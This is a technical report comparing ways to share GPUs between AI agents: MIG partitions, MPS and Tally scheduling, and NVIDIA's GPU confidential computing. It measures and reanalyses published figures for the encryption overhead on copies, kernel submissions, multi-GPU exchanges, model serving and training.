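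Another solution is to shrink the model. Schieffer and colleagues fitted the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 into the smallest partition by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, with some loss of quality.

Slices can also be idle because their owner has no work to run. In the training tests by Robroek and colleagues, MIG worked well when all partitions stayed busy. Seven small models trained together took 60–80% longer than one model alone, so total throughput was about four times as high. But when a medium-sized model shared the GPU with smaller ones that finished early, MIG was much slower than MPS or simple time-sharing, because the medium-sized model couldn't use the slices the smaller ones had left.

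An operator can change the partitions only after stopping the programs that use them. Zhao and colleagues report that the change takes several seconds and that programs need between seconds and minutes to resume. That is far too slow to change the partitions for each of an agent's requests. MIG suits an agent service with steady demand, or one with enough agents per partition to even out their bursts. Agents from one company could share a partition by running under MPS inside it.

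### Protection from delay and protection of secrets

Much of the research on GPU sharing aims at performance isolation, which keeps one program from slowing another. A system can provide this without providing security isolation, which keeps one program from influencing another or reading its data.

Tally, a system by Zhao and colleagues, gives one program priority and fills the idle time with background training. It breaks the training job's GPU kernels into small groups of blocks, or makes them stop between blocks, so the GPU is free again almost immediately. On an A100, Tally increased the latency of the slowest 1% of priority requests by an average of 7.2%, compared with 188.9% for the earlier system TGS, 252.3% for ordinary time-slicing and 345.0% for MPS. The modified kernels ran about 25% slower, but only the background job used them.

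Zhao and colleagues argue that GPUs can switch only between whole kernels, but measurements by Khodabandehlou and colleagues show that time-slicing interrupts kernels partway through. Khodabandehlou and colleagues also found that Tally met deadlines for only 24.5% of requests, mainly because the released version lacks a standard NVIDIA library and runs many models too slowly even when they have the GPU to themselves. The 7.2% figure may still hold for programs that don't need the library.

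Tally protects performance but not secrecy, because it controls when work runs and does not clear or divide the caches. Khodabandehlou and colleagues state the same limit for Berth. They assume that one operator starts every program, and a hostile program could lengthen its own turns because changing that setting needs no special permission.

MIG comes closest to security isolation, because its partitions have separate compute units, memory and cache. But researchers have found that information can leak through parts of the GPU that partitions still share. MIG alone also does not keep out the host. GPU confidential computing (GPU-CC), a mode designed for that purpose, blocks the host from accessing the GPU's memory and encrypts traffic to and from the confidential VM.

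MIG is therefore the minimum sensible isolation for two agents from different companies sharing a GPU, and separate GPUs are safer for highly sensitive data. MPS, Green Contexts and systems such as Tally are suitable within one company's security domain, where the main concern is one workload slowing another.

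## Why encrypted GPU isolation slows some operations and not others

GPU confidential computing (GPU-CC), which isolates a GPU from the host, barely slows arithmetic because the GPU computes on unencrypted data. But copying a large amount of data from the CPU to the GPU takes about five times as long as usual, and launching a single GPU kernel takes about four times as long.

### From private memory to the GPU

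Suppose one of our two agents runs in a confidential VM and asks its ranking model to score a document. A GPU normally fetches such data by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads main memory without the CPU's help. But the confidential VM's private memory is closed to devices. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the alternative route on an H100 from NVIDIA's open driver code and from calls they intercepted in the closed parts:

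1. At start-up, the driver and the GPU agree on a secret and derive their keys from it. The GPU's eight logical copy engines have 32 keys in all, with separate ones for each direction.
2. The CPU encrypts the document and writes it to a staging buffer, a region of unprotected memory that the GPU can read.
3. A copy engine fetches the encrypted document over PCIe.
4. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered the document, decrypts it and stores it in a protected part of GPU memory.
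5. The score comes back by the reverse route. The copy engine encrypts it, and the CPU decrypts it into private memory.

Asad and Grunseid confirmed the last step on a B200, a GPU from the Blackwell generation, which followed Hopper. They counted 17,505 decryption calls on the CPU while 8.25 GiB of data came back from the GPU. Each call covered about 517 KB, which matches the size of the staging buffers.

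The commands that start GPU kernels, and their settings, also need protection in transit. Gu and colleagues could not observe how this works for ordinary programs because CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, is partly closed-source. They infer that CUDA encrypts the settings and that a security processor on the GPU fetches, checks and decrypts them.

They did observe a similar route in the driver that manages memory shared by the CPU and GPU. There, a fixed command decrypts the next command into protected GPU memory, and that next command then starts the real work. If CUDA does something similar, each submission takes several steps instead of one.

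### Why arithmetic runs at full speed

Encryption protects a confidential VM's main memory from a probe on the wires. The H100's memory is in the same package as the GPU chip, and NVIDIA does not claim that GPU-CC stops attacks that open the package, so NVIDIA can protect this memory with access checks instead of encryption. A firewall blocks the host from the protected memory and hides most of the GPU's control registers. When Gu and colleagues read the whole register space with GPU-CC on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero.

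The compute units therefore read and write unencrypted data. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested this on a B300, a newer Blackwell GPU, by chaining 96,000 matrix multiplications into one unit of work so that the CPU had nothing to do between multiplications. The chain took 7,038 milliseconds with GPU-CC and 7,029 without, a difference of 0.12%.

The table compares this kind of work with operations that cross a protected boundary. Yin and Wang measured the multiplication and the copies, and Asad and Grunseid measured the last two rows.

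| Operation | Without GPU-CC | With GPU-CC | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 1,574 trillion operations/s | 1,570 trillion operations/s | 1.00 |
| Large copy, CPU to GPU | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s | 4.9 |
| Large copy, GPU to CPU | 57.4 GB/s | 12.1 GB/s | 4.8 |
| 32-byte copy, GPU to CPU | 17 µs | 40 µs | 2.4 |
| Submission of one GPU kernel | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs | 4.6 |
| Small write to another GPU | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 |

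Asad and Grunseid's baseline is an ordinary virtual machine, and their protected runs used a confidential VM as well as GPU-CC.

One B300 result fits this pattern less well. A test that accessed 1 GiB of GPU memory ran 8.8% slower with GPU-CC, at 2,879 GB/s instead of 3,156. Yin and Wang call this a modest drop and still describe GPU memory as running at parity. At these speeds, one pass over 1 GiB takes about 33 microseconds longer with GPU-CC (0.373 milliseconds instead of 0.340). If each pass began with its own GPU kernel, the slower submission could explain much of the loss without any slowdown in the memory. The B300 figures come from single runs, so repeating this test would be useful.

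GPU-CC also reserved 700 MB of memory on the B200, less than 0.4% of the usable 183 GB, whatever the workload.

### Large copies

The speed of large copies hardly depends on the GPU. Yin and Wang measured about 10 GB/s on an older H200 and 11.5–11.7 GB/s on the RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell card with a different type of memory. The limit comes mainly from the CPU. Asad and Grunseid found that one CPU core can encrypt at most about 13.9 GB/s. Their copies ran at about 10 GB/s and kept one core busy with encryption about 77% of the time.

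Adding threads did not raise the speed, which was 10.2 GB/s with one or four threads and fell to 5.4 GB/s with sixteen. Asad and Grunseid ran all these threads in one GPU context. Yin and Wang used several contexts on one RTX Pro 6000, and the combined speed rose from about 5 GB/s with one context to 35 GB/s with 24. Asad and Grunseid's conclusion that the only way to encrypt faster is to use more GPUs is therefore too broad. Extra contexts are slow to set up, however. Eight of them took 5.2 seconds to create and 3.9 seconds to remove, so they suit loading a large model but not a short tool call.

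When a single context transfers data, encryption takes most of the time. Yin and Wang argue that encryption speed does not limit transfers, because switching off the CPU's widest encryption instructions reduced the combined speed in both directions by only 3.4%. But that speed started at 40.4 GB/s, well above the roughly 23 GB/s that one context can carry in both directions, so their test probably spread the encryption over several cores.

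GPU-CC also makes copying data to the GPU slower from pinned memory, which is locked in place so that the GPU can fetch from it directly, than from ordinary memory. Without GPU-CC, pinned memory is faster, so programmers usually pin the memory they copy from. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, tested both kinds of memory on a B300 for Tinfoil, a company that serves models from TEEs. With GPU-CC, copies from pinned memory slowed from 55.7 GB/s to between 4 and 11 GB/s, while copies from ordinary memory slowed only from 19.2 to 15.0 GB/s. At these speeds, loading a 10 GB ranking model would take 0.9–2.5 seconds from pinned memory and about 0.7 seconds from ordinary memory, compared with 0.2 seconds from pinned memory without GPU-CC. Verma and Drean guess that NVIDIA has not yet optimized copies from pinned memory under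 GPU-CC.

### Copies that no longer overlap

A program can normally hide much of its copying time by putting copies and calculations in separate streams, which are queues of work within one context. The GPU works on several streams at once. In tests by Yin and Wang without GPU-CC, using 16 streams instead of one cut the average time for a 32-byte copy from 17 microseconds to 13. With GPU-CC, the time barely changed, from 40 microseconds to 39.

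GPU-CC can also make the CPU wait. CUDA lets a program start a copy and continue before it finishes, but with GPU-CC the call did not return until the copy had finished. This matters for text generation because the CPU has to read back each new token. If the thread that prepares the next step is waiting for that copy, the GPU runs out of work, even though the copy contains only a few bytes.

Software can avoid most of this delay without speeding up the copy. According to Verma and Drean, the serving programs TensorRT-LLM and SGLang give the copy to a separate thread, which waits for it to finish while the main thread prepares the next step. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* also recommends this change. GPU-CC overhead can therefore vary greatly between serving programs on identical hardware.

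### How long a small copy takes

Published figures for the fixed time per copy differ by a factor of 50 or more, but they refer to different quantities. Yin and Wang give about 330 microseconds, while Asad and Grunseid give 3 to 6.

Asad and Grunseid's 3–6 microseconds covers only the CPU's preparation for encryption. Complete copies took much longer. Calculated from their speeds, a 4 KB copy at 0.13 GB/s took about 31 microseconds, and a 64 KB copy at 1.86 GB/s took about 35. Both are close to the 40 microseconds that Yin and Wang measured for a 32-byte copy.

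Yin and Wang estimated the 330 microseconds from timings and profiles inside the virtual machine. They did not trace the driver or the copy engine. In their profile of vLLM, copies that first had to allocate new pinned memory took an average of 1,389 microseconds with GPU-CC and 32 without. Copies into existing memory took 31 microseconds with GPU-CC and 25 without.

vLLM ran faster when Yin and Wang turned off the feature meant to overlap one step's copies with the next step's work. Changing vLLM to reuse a pinned buffer did not speed it up, which suggests that new memory was not the cause of the long copies. They may instead have spent most of their time waiting for other transfers in the same context.

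The best-supported estimate is that a small copy takes 30–40 microseconds when nothing is queued ahead of it. In Yin and Wang's 32-byte test, about 23 of those microseconds are due to GPU-CC. Copies in a busy program can take much longer because they wait in a queue, so a fixed time per copy doesn't describe their delay well.

### Sending GPU kernels singly or as one graph

NVIDIA says that slower work submission often matters more for model serving than slower copies do. Verma and Drean found that the time per submission on B300s rose from 7.4 to 26 microseconds, an increase of nearly 19 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid measured an increase of 12 microseconds on one B200. The number of GPUs may explain part of the difference. Verma and Drean found about twice the overhead when a confidential VM used several Blackwell GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per submission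 in a group of eight. The overhead did not increase this way on Hopper GPUs.

The cause of the delay remains uncertain. Asad and Grunseid attribute it to encrypted messages to the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU, and cite Gu and colleagues. But Gu and colleagues found that this processor communicates only with NVIDIA's driver in the operating-system kernel, while ordinary programs launch GPU kernels mainly through NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software, which runs outside the operating-system kernel. Verma and Drean report that most of the delay comes from set-up before the encryption, and leave the explanation to NVIDIA. The prospects for removing the delay may depend on which account is right.

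A CUDA graph is a recorded series of GPU kernels that the CPU starts with one command. Asad and Grunseid compared such a graph with separate submissions in a synthetic test that imitates one step of text generation for eight requests at a time. The step has 36 layers with five matrix multiplications each, plus one operation that produces the scores for the next token, which makes 181 submissions.

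| How the CPU sends the step | Without GPU-CC | With GPU-CC | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate submissions | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 3,714 µs |
| One CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 89 µs |

As in the cost-model example, 12 microseconds per submission explains only about 58% of the extra time. Asad and Grunseid give no cause for the rest, although they call 12 microseconds a minimum. The copy that returns the chosen token can't explain much of it, because the graph version also returns a token and its total increase was only 89 microseconds.

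Even the 58% may be too high, because it holds only if the GPU waits for each submission. Normally the CPU sends work before the GPU needs it. Without GPU-CC, the CPU takes 181 × 3.45 = 624 microseconds to send the whole step and the GPU takes about 2,500 to run it, so most of the sending happens while the GPU is busy. With GPU-CC, sending takes 181 × 15.7 = 2,842 microseconds. If the GPU could still work in parallel, the step should take slightly longer than 2,842 microseconds, but it takes 6,358.

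The submissions in this test therefore probably took longer than the simple one that Asad and Grunseid timed, perhaps because the mathematical library does additional work for each multiplication. If the CPU was the bottleneck throughout, each submission took 6,358 / 181 = 35 microseconds. Timing the individual submissions inside the step would settle the question. Until then, the 20.5 extra microseconds per submission implied by the whole step is a safer basis for estimates than 12. At that rate, a ranking model that sends 100 GPU kernels per document would take about 2 milliseconds longer per document.

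Serving programs often record only parts of a step. Asad and Grunseid count about 185 submissions per step that vLLM still makes because it splits the graph at every attention layer, which relates tokens to one another. At 12 microseconds each, these submissions would add 2.2 milliseconds per step, close to the 2.28 milliseconds they measured with eight requests at a time.

Yin and Wang reject this explanation for their vLLM test. When they turned CUDA graphs off, the protected and unprotected systems slowed equally, and small copies accounted for nearly all the extra time in their profile. With 128 requests running at once, each step took 8.7 milliseconds longer with GPU-CC. An extra 2.2 milliseconds for submissions would be only a quarter of that, so the two results are compatible if the type of crossing that adds the most time changes with the load.

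### Exchanges between GPUs

A model too large for one GPU runs on several, which exchange partial results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. GPU-CC on Hopper leaves this traffic unencrypted and assigns the whole group of connected GPUs to one customer. Blackwell encrypts the traffic, so several customers can use separate sets of GPUs on the same network.

Verma and Drean measured almost the same delay on Blackwell and Hopper, although one would expect the encryption to slow Blackwell down. Each exchange of up to 1 MB took an extra 10–15 microseconds on Blackwell and 9–13 on Hopper, so encryption on the wire can't be the main cause. Verma and Drean attribute the delay to work that the GPU's firmware does for each exchange. Asad and Grunseid measured a similar delay for a small write, an extra 10.8 microseconds.

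Large transfers lose some bandwidth too. Verma and Drean found that Blackwell kept 89% of its normal speed and Hopper 94%. Asad and Grunseid report a 10% loss for two common exchanges among four B200s, but their own figures show larger losses. Bandwidth fell 16%, from 185 to 156 GB/s, for an all-reduce, which adds up results from all the GPUs and gives each one the total. It fell 13%, from 149 to 130 GB/s, for an exchange in which every GPU sends different data to every other.

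We estimate from the all-reduce speeds that the lower bandwidth adds about 1 microsecond per megabyte, so a fixed delay of 12 microseconds adds more time for any exchange below about 12 MB. Suppose a model represents each token with 8,192 numbers of two bytes, or 16 KB. When it generates one token for each of eight requests, it exchanges 128 KB at a time, and nearly all the extra time comes from the fixed delay. When it reads a 1,000-token prompt, each exchange is about 16 MB, and the lower bandwidth adds slightly more time than the fixed delay.

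With GPU-CC on Blackwell, the switch that connects the GPUs also can't do the additions in an all-reduce, because it is outside the protected area and handles only encrypted data. Normally, each GPU sends its data to the switch once and receives the total. Under GPU-CC, the GPUs must pass partial sums among themselves and add them. With eight GPUs in a ring, each sends 2 × 7/8 = 1.75 times its own data. On Hopper, the switch is inside the protected area and can still do the additions.

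Some GPU kernels that depend on the switch also stop working, even if they use it for only a small part of their task. NVIDIA changed one such kernel in SGLang to use ordinary GPU memory instead. Neither group measured how much of the total slowdown comes from losing the switch's arithmetic. The loss should matter most for models with every layer split across GPUs, because they need an all-reduce after each part of each layer.

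NVLink is still far faster than the route through the CPU. Yin and Wang measured NVLink at 510 GB/s between two B300s inside one confidential VM, about 45 times the speed of a protected copy from the CPU. It therefore makes sense to keep data on the GPUs whenever it fits there.

### Encryption at the device

TEE-I/O is a set of hardware features that would make the staging buffer unnecessary. As Gu and colleagues describe it, trusted firmware first checks the GPU's identity and software, and the confidential VM then accepts the GPU into its security domain. After that, the GPU may read and write the VM's private memory directly. Encryption hardware at both ends of the PCIe link protects data in transit, so the CPU no longer has to encrypt each copy in software.

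TEE-I/O should restore much of the copying speed and let copies overlap again. It would also allow direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, which GPU-CC currently blocks, if both devices supported the standard. The benefit for submissions is less certain because it depends on how much of their delay comes from the staging route rather than the GPU's firmware. TEE-I/O would not restore the switch's arithmetic, since NVLink traffic doesn't use the PCIe link. Verma and Drean expect NVIDIA to be able to fix the slow submissions but consider the loss of the switch's arithmetic more structural.

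Parts of TEE-I/O have shipped. Intel says its Xeon 6 processors support TDX Connect, its version of TEE-I/O. Linux 6.19 added the first support for PCIe encryption and device checks in February 2026. The same month, Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, proposed code for AMD's version that covers the second of four planned phases. Direct access to private memory is planned for the third phase.

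A complete route to an NVIDIA GPU without staging buffers was still unavailable in mid-2026. Gu and colleagues report that, as of version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, both Hopper and Blackwell could use only staging buffers. Asad and Grunseid, who used a later driver, wrote in June that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system. Intel lists a specification for a simplified TDX Connect dated September 2026, so the design was still changing. In its product material, *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA claims performance comparable to unencrypted models on Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. All the measurements above come from Hopper and Blackwell GPUs with staging buffers.

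## What encrypted isolation costs in model serving and training

On GPUs of the same generation, GPU-CC can add almost nothing to the time per token or more than double it. Most of the difference comes from the serving software and how much work the GPU does between exchanges with the CPU. Tuned servers that generate long answers usually lose 1–8% of their throughput, while servers running unmodified software often lose 10–40%. In published training runs on eight GPUs, the loss ranged from about 10% to 32%.

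### Steps, batches and split models

During prefill, the model processes the prompt in one large block of GPU computation and produces the first output token. During decode, it generates the remaining tokens one per step. The model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache, so it doesn't have to process the prompt again at every step.

Servers usually combine several requests into a batch, and each decode step produces one token for every request in the batch. GPU-CC adds a roughly fixed time to each step, mainly through slower submissions and copies. Large models and large batches make steps longer, which reduces the relative slowdown. An extra 2 milliseconds lengthens a 5-millisecond step by 40% but a 20-millisecond step by only 10%.

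Tensor parallelism splits every layer across several GPUs, which must then exchange data frequently through all-reduces. Data parallelism and expert parallelism need fewer of these exchanges. Data parallelism gives each GPU its own requests. Expert parallelism is suited to mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks (experts) for each token. It places different experts on different GPUs.

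### Serving from one GPU

Three of the main sources come from companies that sell confidential computing: Confidential.ai (Asad and Grunseid), Phala (Yin and Wang) and Tinfoil (Verma and Drean). Their measurements often show a higher overhead than the advertising does. Phala advertises an overhead below 5% on H100 and H200 GPUs in *Confidential LLMs*, but Yin and Wang measured a throughput loss of 11% on an H200. The table also includes H100 results from Chrapek and colleagues and from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, by Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Mozilla's Anonym.

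| Source | Model | GPU | Serving software | Requests at a time | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B | B200 | SGLang, unmodified | 16–64 | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Nemotron-3-Super-120B | B200 | SGLang, overlap off | 16–64 | 2–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5-72B | B200 | SGLang, patched | 1–32 | Under 1% |
| Yin and Wang | Qwen3.6-27B | B300 | vLLM, default settings | 128 | 21–26% |
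| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B | B300 | vLLM, default settings | 8 | 11–22% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Qwen3-30B | H100 | Not stated | Up to 100 | 10–17% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | H100 | vLLM | Various | 4–8% |

The two extremes in Asad and Grunseid's results show how much the slowdown depends on the software. Unmodified SGLang normally prepares the next step while the GPU runs the current one, but the blocking copies under GPU-CC prevent this overlap. For Qwen3-8B with 64 requests, GPU utilization fell from 74% to 57%, and the time per token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds. Nemotron can't start a step until it has the previous step's result, so SGLang turns the overlap off for this model even without GPU-CC.

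Nemotron's steps are also longer, at 21.8 milliseconds with 64 requests. If each step had taken an extra 2.8 milliseconds, as it did for Qwen3-8B, time per token would have risen by 13%. It rose by only 1.7%, so the longer steps explain part of the difference and the missing overlap explains most of the rest.

In a single-GPU test by Asad and Grunseid, patching SGLang to move the blocking copy to a separate thread cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds. They don't name the model, but 5.63 milliseconds is within 3% of Qwen3-8B's time without GPU-CC. This is better evidence than their claim that the patch reduced the loss on "the same single-GPU workload" to under 1%. For that claim, they compared an 8-billion-parameter model on unmodified SGLang with a 72-billion-parameter model on the patched version, and the larger model's longer steps would have reduced the loss anyway.

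On unmodified software, GPU-CC increased the GPU's energy use per token by 29%, although they conclude that it doesn't affect energy use. Their reason is that a GPU draws less power while it waits, but a slower server needs that power for longer. Running Qwen3-8B with 64 requests, the GPU drew 687 watts at 11,137 tokens per second without GPU-CC and 543 watts at 6,805 with it, or 0.062 and 0.080 joules per token.

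### Turning the overlap off

Yin and Wang changed one vLLM setting to stop the overlap. These are the results for Qwen3.6-27B on a B300 with 128 concurrent requests.

| vLLM scheduling | Without GPU-CC | With GPU-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapped (default) | 4,522 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s |
| One step after another | 4,153 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s |

The change recovered 57% of the lost throughput, leaving throughput 9% below the 4,522 tokens per second reached without GPU-CC and with the overlap on. Yin and Wang put the remaining overhead at about 1% because they compare the two systems with the overlap off. An operator who doesn't need GPU-CC would leave it on, so the 9% figure is more useful. On a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, GPU-CC reduced throughput from 5,282 to 3,981 tokens per second, and the same change raised it to 4,296, still 19% below normal.

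A patch of about 30 lines kept the overlap and moved the blocking copy to another thread. With 512 requests, it raised throughput under GPU-CC from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 without GPU-CC. This closed about half of the gap. Yin and Wang report closing up to 92% of it, but 92% is the ratio of 5,518 to 6,020. They lost access to the B300 before they could repeat the test. On an H200, the same idea raised throughput under GPU-CC by 6–7%.

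Most of their B300 results are single runs. The loss for Qwen3.6-27B was 13% over a whole benchmark, including start-up, and 26% in a steady period with 128 requests. Their smallest loss, 1.1% for GPT-OSS-120B, is weak evidence of low overhead because requests arrived at a fixed 1.19 per second, which left the server with spare capacity. GLM-4.7-Flash slowed the most, running 1.3 to 2.4 times slower with GPU-CC. The worst case was a single request with speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together. Verma and Drean also found that speculative decoding raised the overhead on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

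Overhead can't be predicted from the choice of serving program alone. Verma and Drean measured as little as about 1% extra time per token with NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. They group SGLang with it as software adapted to GPU-CC because they used a version that NVIDIA had optimized. Park and Thans (2026) found nearly the opposite ranking in a university study, *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs*, where vLLM lost 1–13% of its throughput and SGLang lost 3–66%. An operator should therefore check whether the exact version includes the separate copying thread.

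Park and Thans also found that the increase in total time per request was often twice the throughput overhead, because slower processing made requests wait in a queue.

### Queues on an H100

Queues also explain the most striking figures from Wang and colleagues, who tested an H100 in a TDX machine on Google Cloud. When requests arrived at a fixed rate, the first token took 21.8% longer to arrive with protection on for Mistral-7B and 27.8% longer for Qwen3-30B-A3B. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but these are percentages of the throughput with protection on. As percentages of the throughput without protection, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

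The server in this test was heavily overloaded. Ten requests for Mistral-7B arrived every second, and each answer had about 1,000 tokens, judging from the published times. At 1,459 tokens per second, even the unprotected server could finish only about 1.5 requests per second. The average wait for a first token was 280 seconds.

In such a queue, each new request waits longer than the one before it, by 1/1.46 − 1/10 = 0.59 seconds without GPU-CC and 1/1.24 − 1/10 = 0.71 seconds with it. The second figure is 21% higher, and the same calculation for Qwen3-30B-A3B gives 26%. Lower throughput therefore accounts for almost all of the measured 22–28% increases, and a user of a lightly loaded server might notice a much smaller delay.

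In a second test, Wang and colleagues kept a constant number of requests in progress. With GPU-CC, Qwen3-30B-A3B reached its limit of 0.84 requests per second at 32 concurrent requests. Without it, throughput rose to 1.01 requests per second at 40 concurrent requests. At 32 concurrent requests, the protected server was saturated, and the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds without GPU-CC. They suggest 15–25% extra capacity as a starting point for similar servers, which is consistent with the 17.5% throughput loss, since offsetting that loss would take 21% more hardware.

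### Serving from several GPUs

Asad and Grunseid's best-supported result is for MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters. They used patched SGLang with 1,024-token prompts, 2,048-token answers and 32 requests at a time. Two sets of five runs on eight B200s showed losses of 2.8% and 3.6%, and five runs on four B200s showed a loss of 1.5%.

Under GPU-CC, four GPUs together produced about 96% as many tokens per second as eight. For this model and load, splitting the layers over fewer GPUs therefore saves far more by freeing hardware than by reducing encryption overhead.

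Short answers raise the overhead because prefill, which involves large encrypted exchanges between the GPUs, then takes up more of the total time. With 256-token answers on eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4%. The corresponding single run with 2,048-token answers showed a 1.1% loss, but another single run at the same settings showed 4.8%, so the 2.8–3.6% from repeated runs is a better estimate. The higher overhead with short answers matters for agents, which may send long prompts and get back short tool commands.

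The way a model is split also affects how the overhead changes with prompt length. The next table gives the throughput lost with 32 requests at a time and 256-token answers.

| Prompt length | MiniMax-M2.7, attention split across 2 GPUs | Qwen3.5-397B, attention not split |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8,000 tokens | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16,000 tokens | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 32,000 tokens | 14.5% | 1.9% |

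When GPUs split the attention layers between them, longer prompts increase the amount of encrypted data they exchange. Without that split, longer prompts mainly add arithmetic, which GPU-CC doesn't slow. The comparison is suggestive but not controlled, since the models differ and one ran on four GPUs and the other on eight.

NVIDIA tested the same Qwen model on a B300 server with patched SGLang. Throughput fell by 1.0–7.5%, averaging 3.9% across the 14 combinations of load and prompt length. Only two reached the 98% of normal performance stated in NVIDIA's headline. NVIDIA also ran the baseline without an SGLang option that can speed up exchanges between GPUs, so operators who normally use it could lose more.

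Verma and Drean measured far larger losses for Kimi K2.6, split across eight B300s and served with ordinary vLLM. Each token took 118% longer with one short request at a time. The increase fell to 99% with four short requests and to 49% with 32 long ones. Splitting the model across four GPUs instead of eight reduced the loss; with a single request, it kept 59% of its normal throughput rather than 46%.

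On patched SGLang, MiniMax-M2.7 also ran across eight GPUs with one request at a time, and GPU-CC made no measurable difference. The models and GPUs differ, but software is the most likely reason for such a large gap. The SGLang result is also hard to reconcile with the fixed delay of 10–15 microseconds that Verma and Drean found for each exchange between GPUs. MiniMax took 5.8 milliseconds per token without GPU-CC, so if each token needed 100 exchanges, a delay of 12 microseconds per exchange would add 21%. SGLang used its own all-reduce for this model, which may avoid most of the delay.

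### Faster GPUs and larger relative losses

For software not adapted to GPU-CC, Verma and Drean suggest planning for a loss of about 14% on busy Hopper servers and 25–30% on Blackwell.

One reason for the difference is that a faster GPU finishes its work sooner, while the time GPU-CC adds stays roughly the same. Adding 3 milliseconds to a 30-millisecond step reduces throughput by 9%, but adding it to a 12-millisecond step reduces throughput by 20%. Yin and Wang saw this effect within the Blackwell generation. A workload that lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 lost about 26% on the faster B300, although the B300 needed a newer version of vLLM.

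The B300 was still faster with GPU-CC on, producing 1.55 to 3.8 times as many tokens per second as the RTX Pro 6000 in matched tests. A larger percentage loss from GPU-CC is therefore a poor reason to choose an older GPU.

Overhead can also be lower for larger models. On a single H200, Verma and Drean measured a throughput overhead of 8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1% for a 70-billion-parameter one.

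### Training

Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which computes how to change the model's weights. The GPUs then apply the changes. Both passes involve a lot of arithmetic, and GPUs that train one model together also exchange large amounts of data.

Asad and Grunseid trained two of their company's models on eight B200s. GPU-CC increased the time per step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds (13%) for a conventional model and from 2.16 to 2.40 seconds (11%) for a mixture-of-experts model. When the conventional model used 8-bit numbers for part of its arithmetic, the increase was 24%, a result not included in their headline range of 10–13%.

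They attribute the whole increase to encrypted exchanges between the GPUs. For the conventional model, lower bandwidth probably can't explain all of it. In their separate test, an all-reduce took 19% longer with GPU-CC. At that rate, exchanges would have to take up 71% of the normal step to add 1.85 seconds. But the model averaged 627 trillion operations per second, about 40% of the speed Yin and Wang measured for plain matrix multiplication on a B300. If a B200 is about as fast, arithmetic alone should take around 40% of the step, leaving about 60% for everything else. Fixed delays per exchange or slower submissions may explain the rest of the increase.

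Verma and Drean report larger losses, also on eight GPUs. Their figures are throughput losses, so the table adds the equivalent increase in run time for comparison with the 11–13% increase that Asad and Grunseid report.

| Model and GPUs | Method | Throughput lost | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, H200 | Full fine-tuning | 18.0% | 22% |
| Gemma 4 31B, H200 | LoRA | 32.3% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, B300 | Full fine-tuning | 21.0% | 27% |
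| Llama 3.3 70B, B300 | LoRA | 29.7% | 42% |

Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, while LoRA freezes them and trains small added matrices called adapters. With LoRA, the data still passes through the entire model, so the CPU sends much the same sequence of kernels to the GPU. But the GPU does less arithmetic because it skips most of the calculations that update the original weights. Verma and Drean argue that this makes each step shorter, so the time GPU-CC adds is a larger share of it.

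A rough calculation supports this for Llama. The backward pass needs about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and about half of that arithmetic is for updating the weights. If LoRA avoids nearly all of that half, its step is two-thirds as long. The same added time then raises the overhead from 27% to 40%, close to the measured 42%. For Gemma, the calculation gives 33%, well below the measured 48%. The adapters' many small operations may explain the gap, since each must be submitted separately.

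The two groups' results for full training could differ for a similar reason, since Asad and Grunseid's conventional model had very long steps. The groups also used different training software and models. Each of Verma and Drean's figures comes from one run per mode, so a difference of a few percentage points means little.

For data-parallel training, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) also attributes the overhead to exchanges between GPUs. It proposes a simple fix, which is to adjust a training setting that controls how much data each exchange carries. Fewer, larger exchanges would reduce the total time lost to any fixed delay per exchange, but the GPUs might have to wait longer for each one to start.

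### Loading models and restoring caches

Yin and Wang cut the time to load GPT-OSS-120B onto a protected B300 from 287 seconds to 8.4.

| Loading method, all with GPU-CC | Time |
|---|---|
| vLLM's default loader | 287.1 s |
| Default loader with 8 threads | 56.8 s |
| Fastsafetensors, an existing faster loader | 36.3 s |
| Eight reusable GPU contexts | 20.0 s |
| Eight contexts prepared in advance | 8.4 s |

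The reported 34-fold slowdown in model loading (287 seconds against 8.4) compares two measurements that both used GPU-CC, so it measures the improvement in software, not the overhead of isolation. At 11.3 GB/s, the speed of a single encrypted connection on the B300, copying the 59 GiB model should take about 5.6 seconds, so encryption was a small part of the original 287 seconds. The 8.4 seconds excludes some of the work of creating and removing the contexts, which the loader does before and after the measured period.

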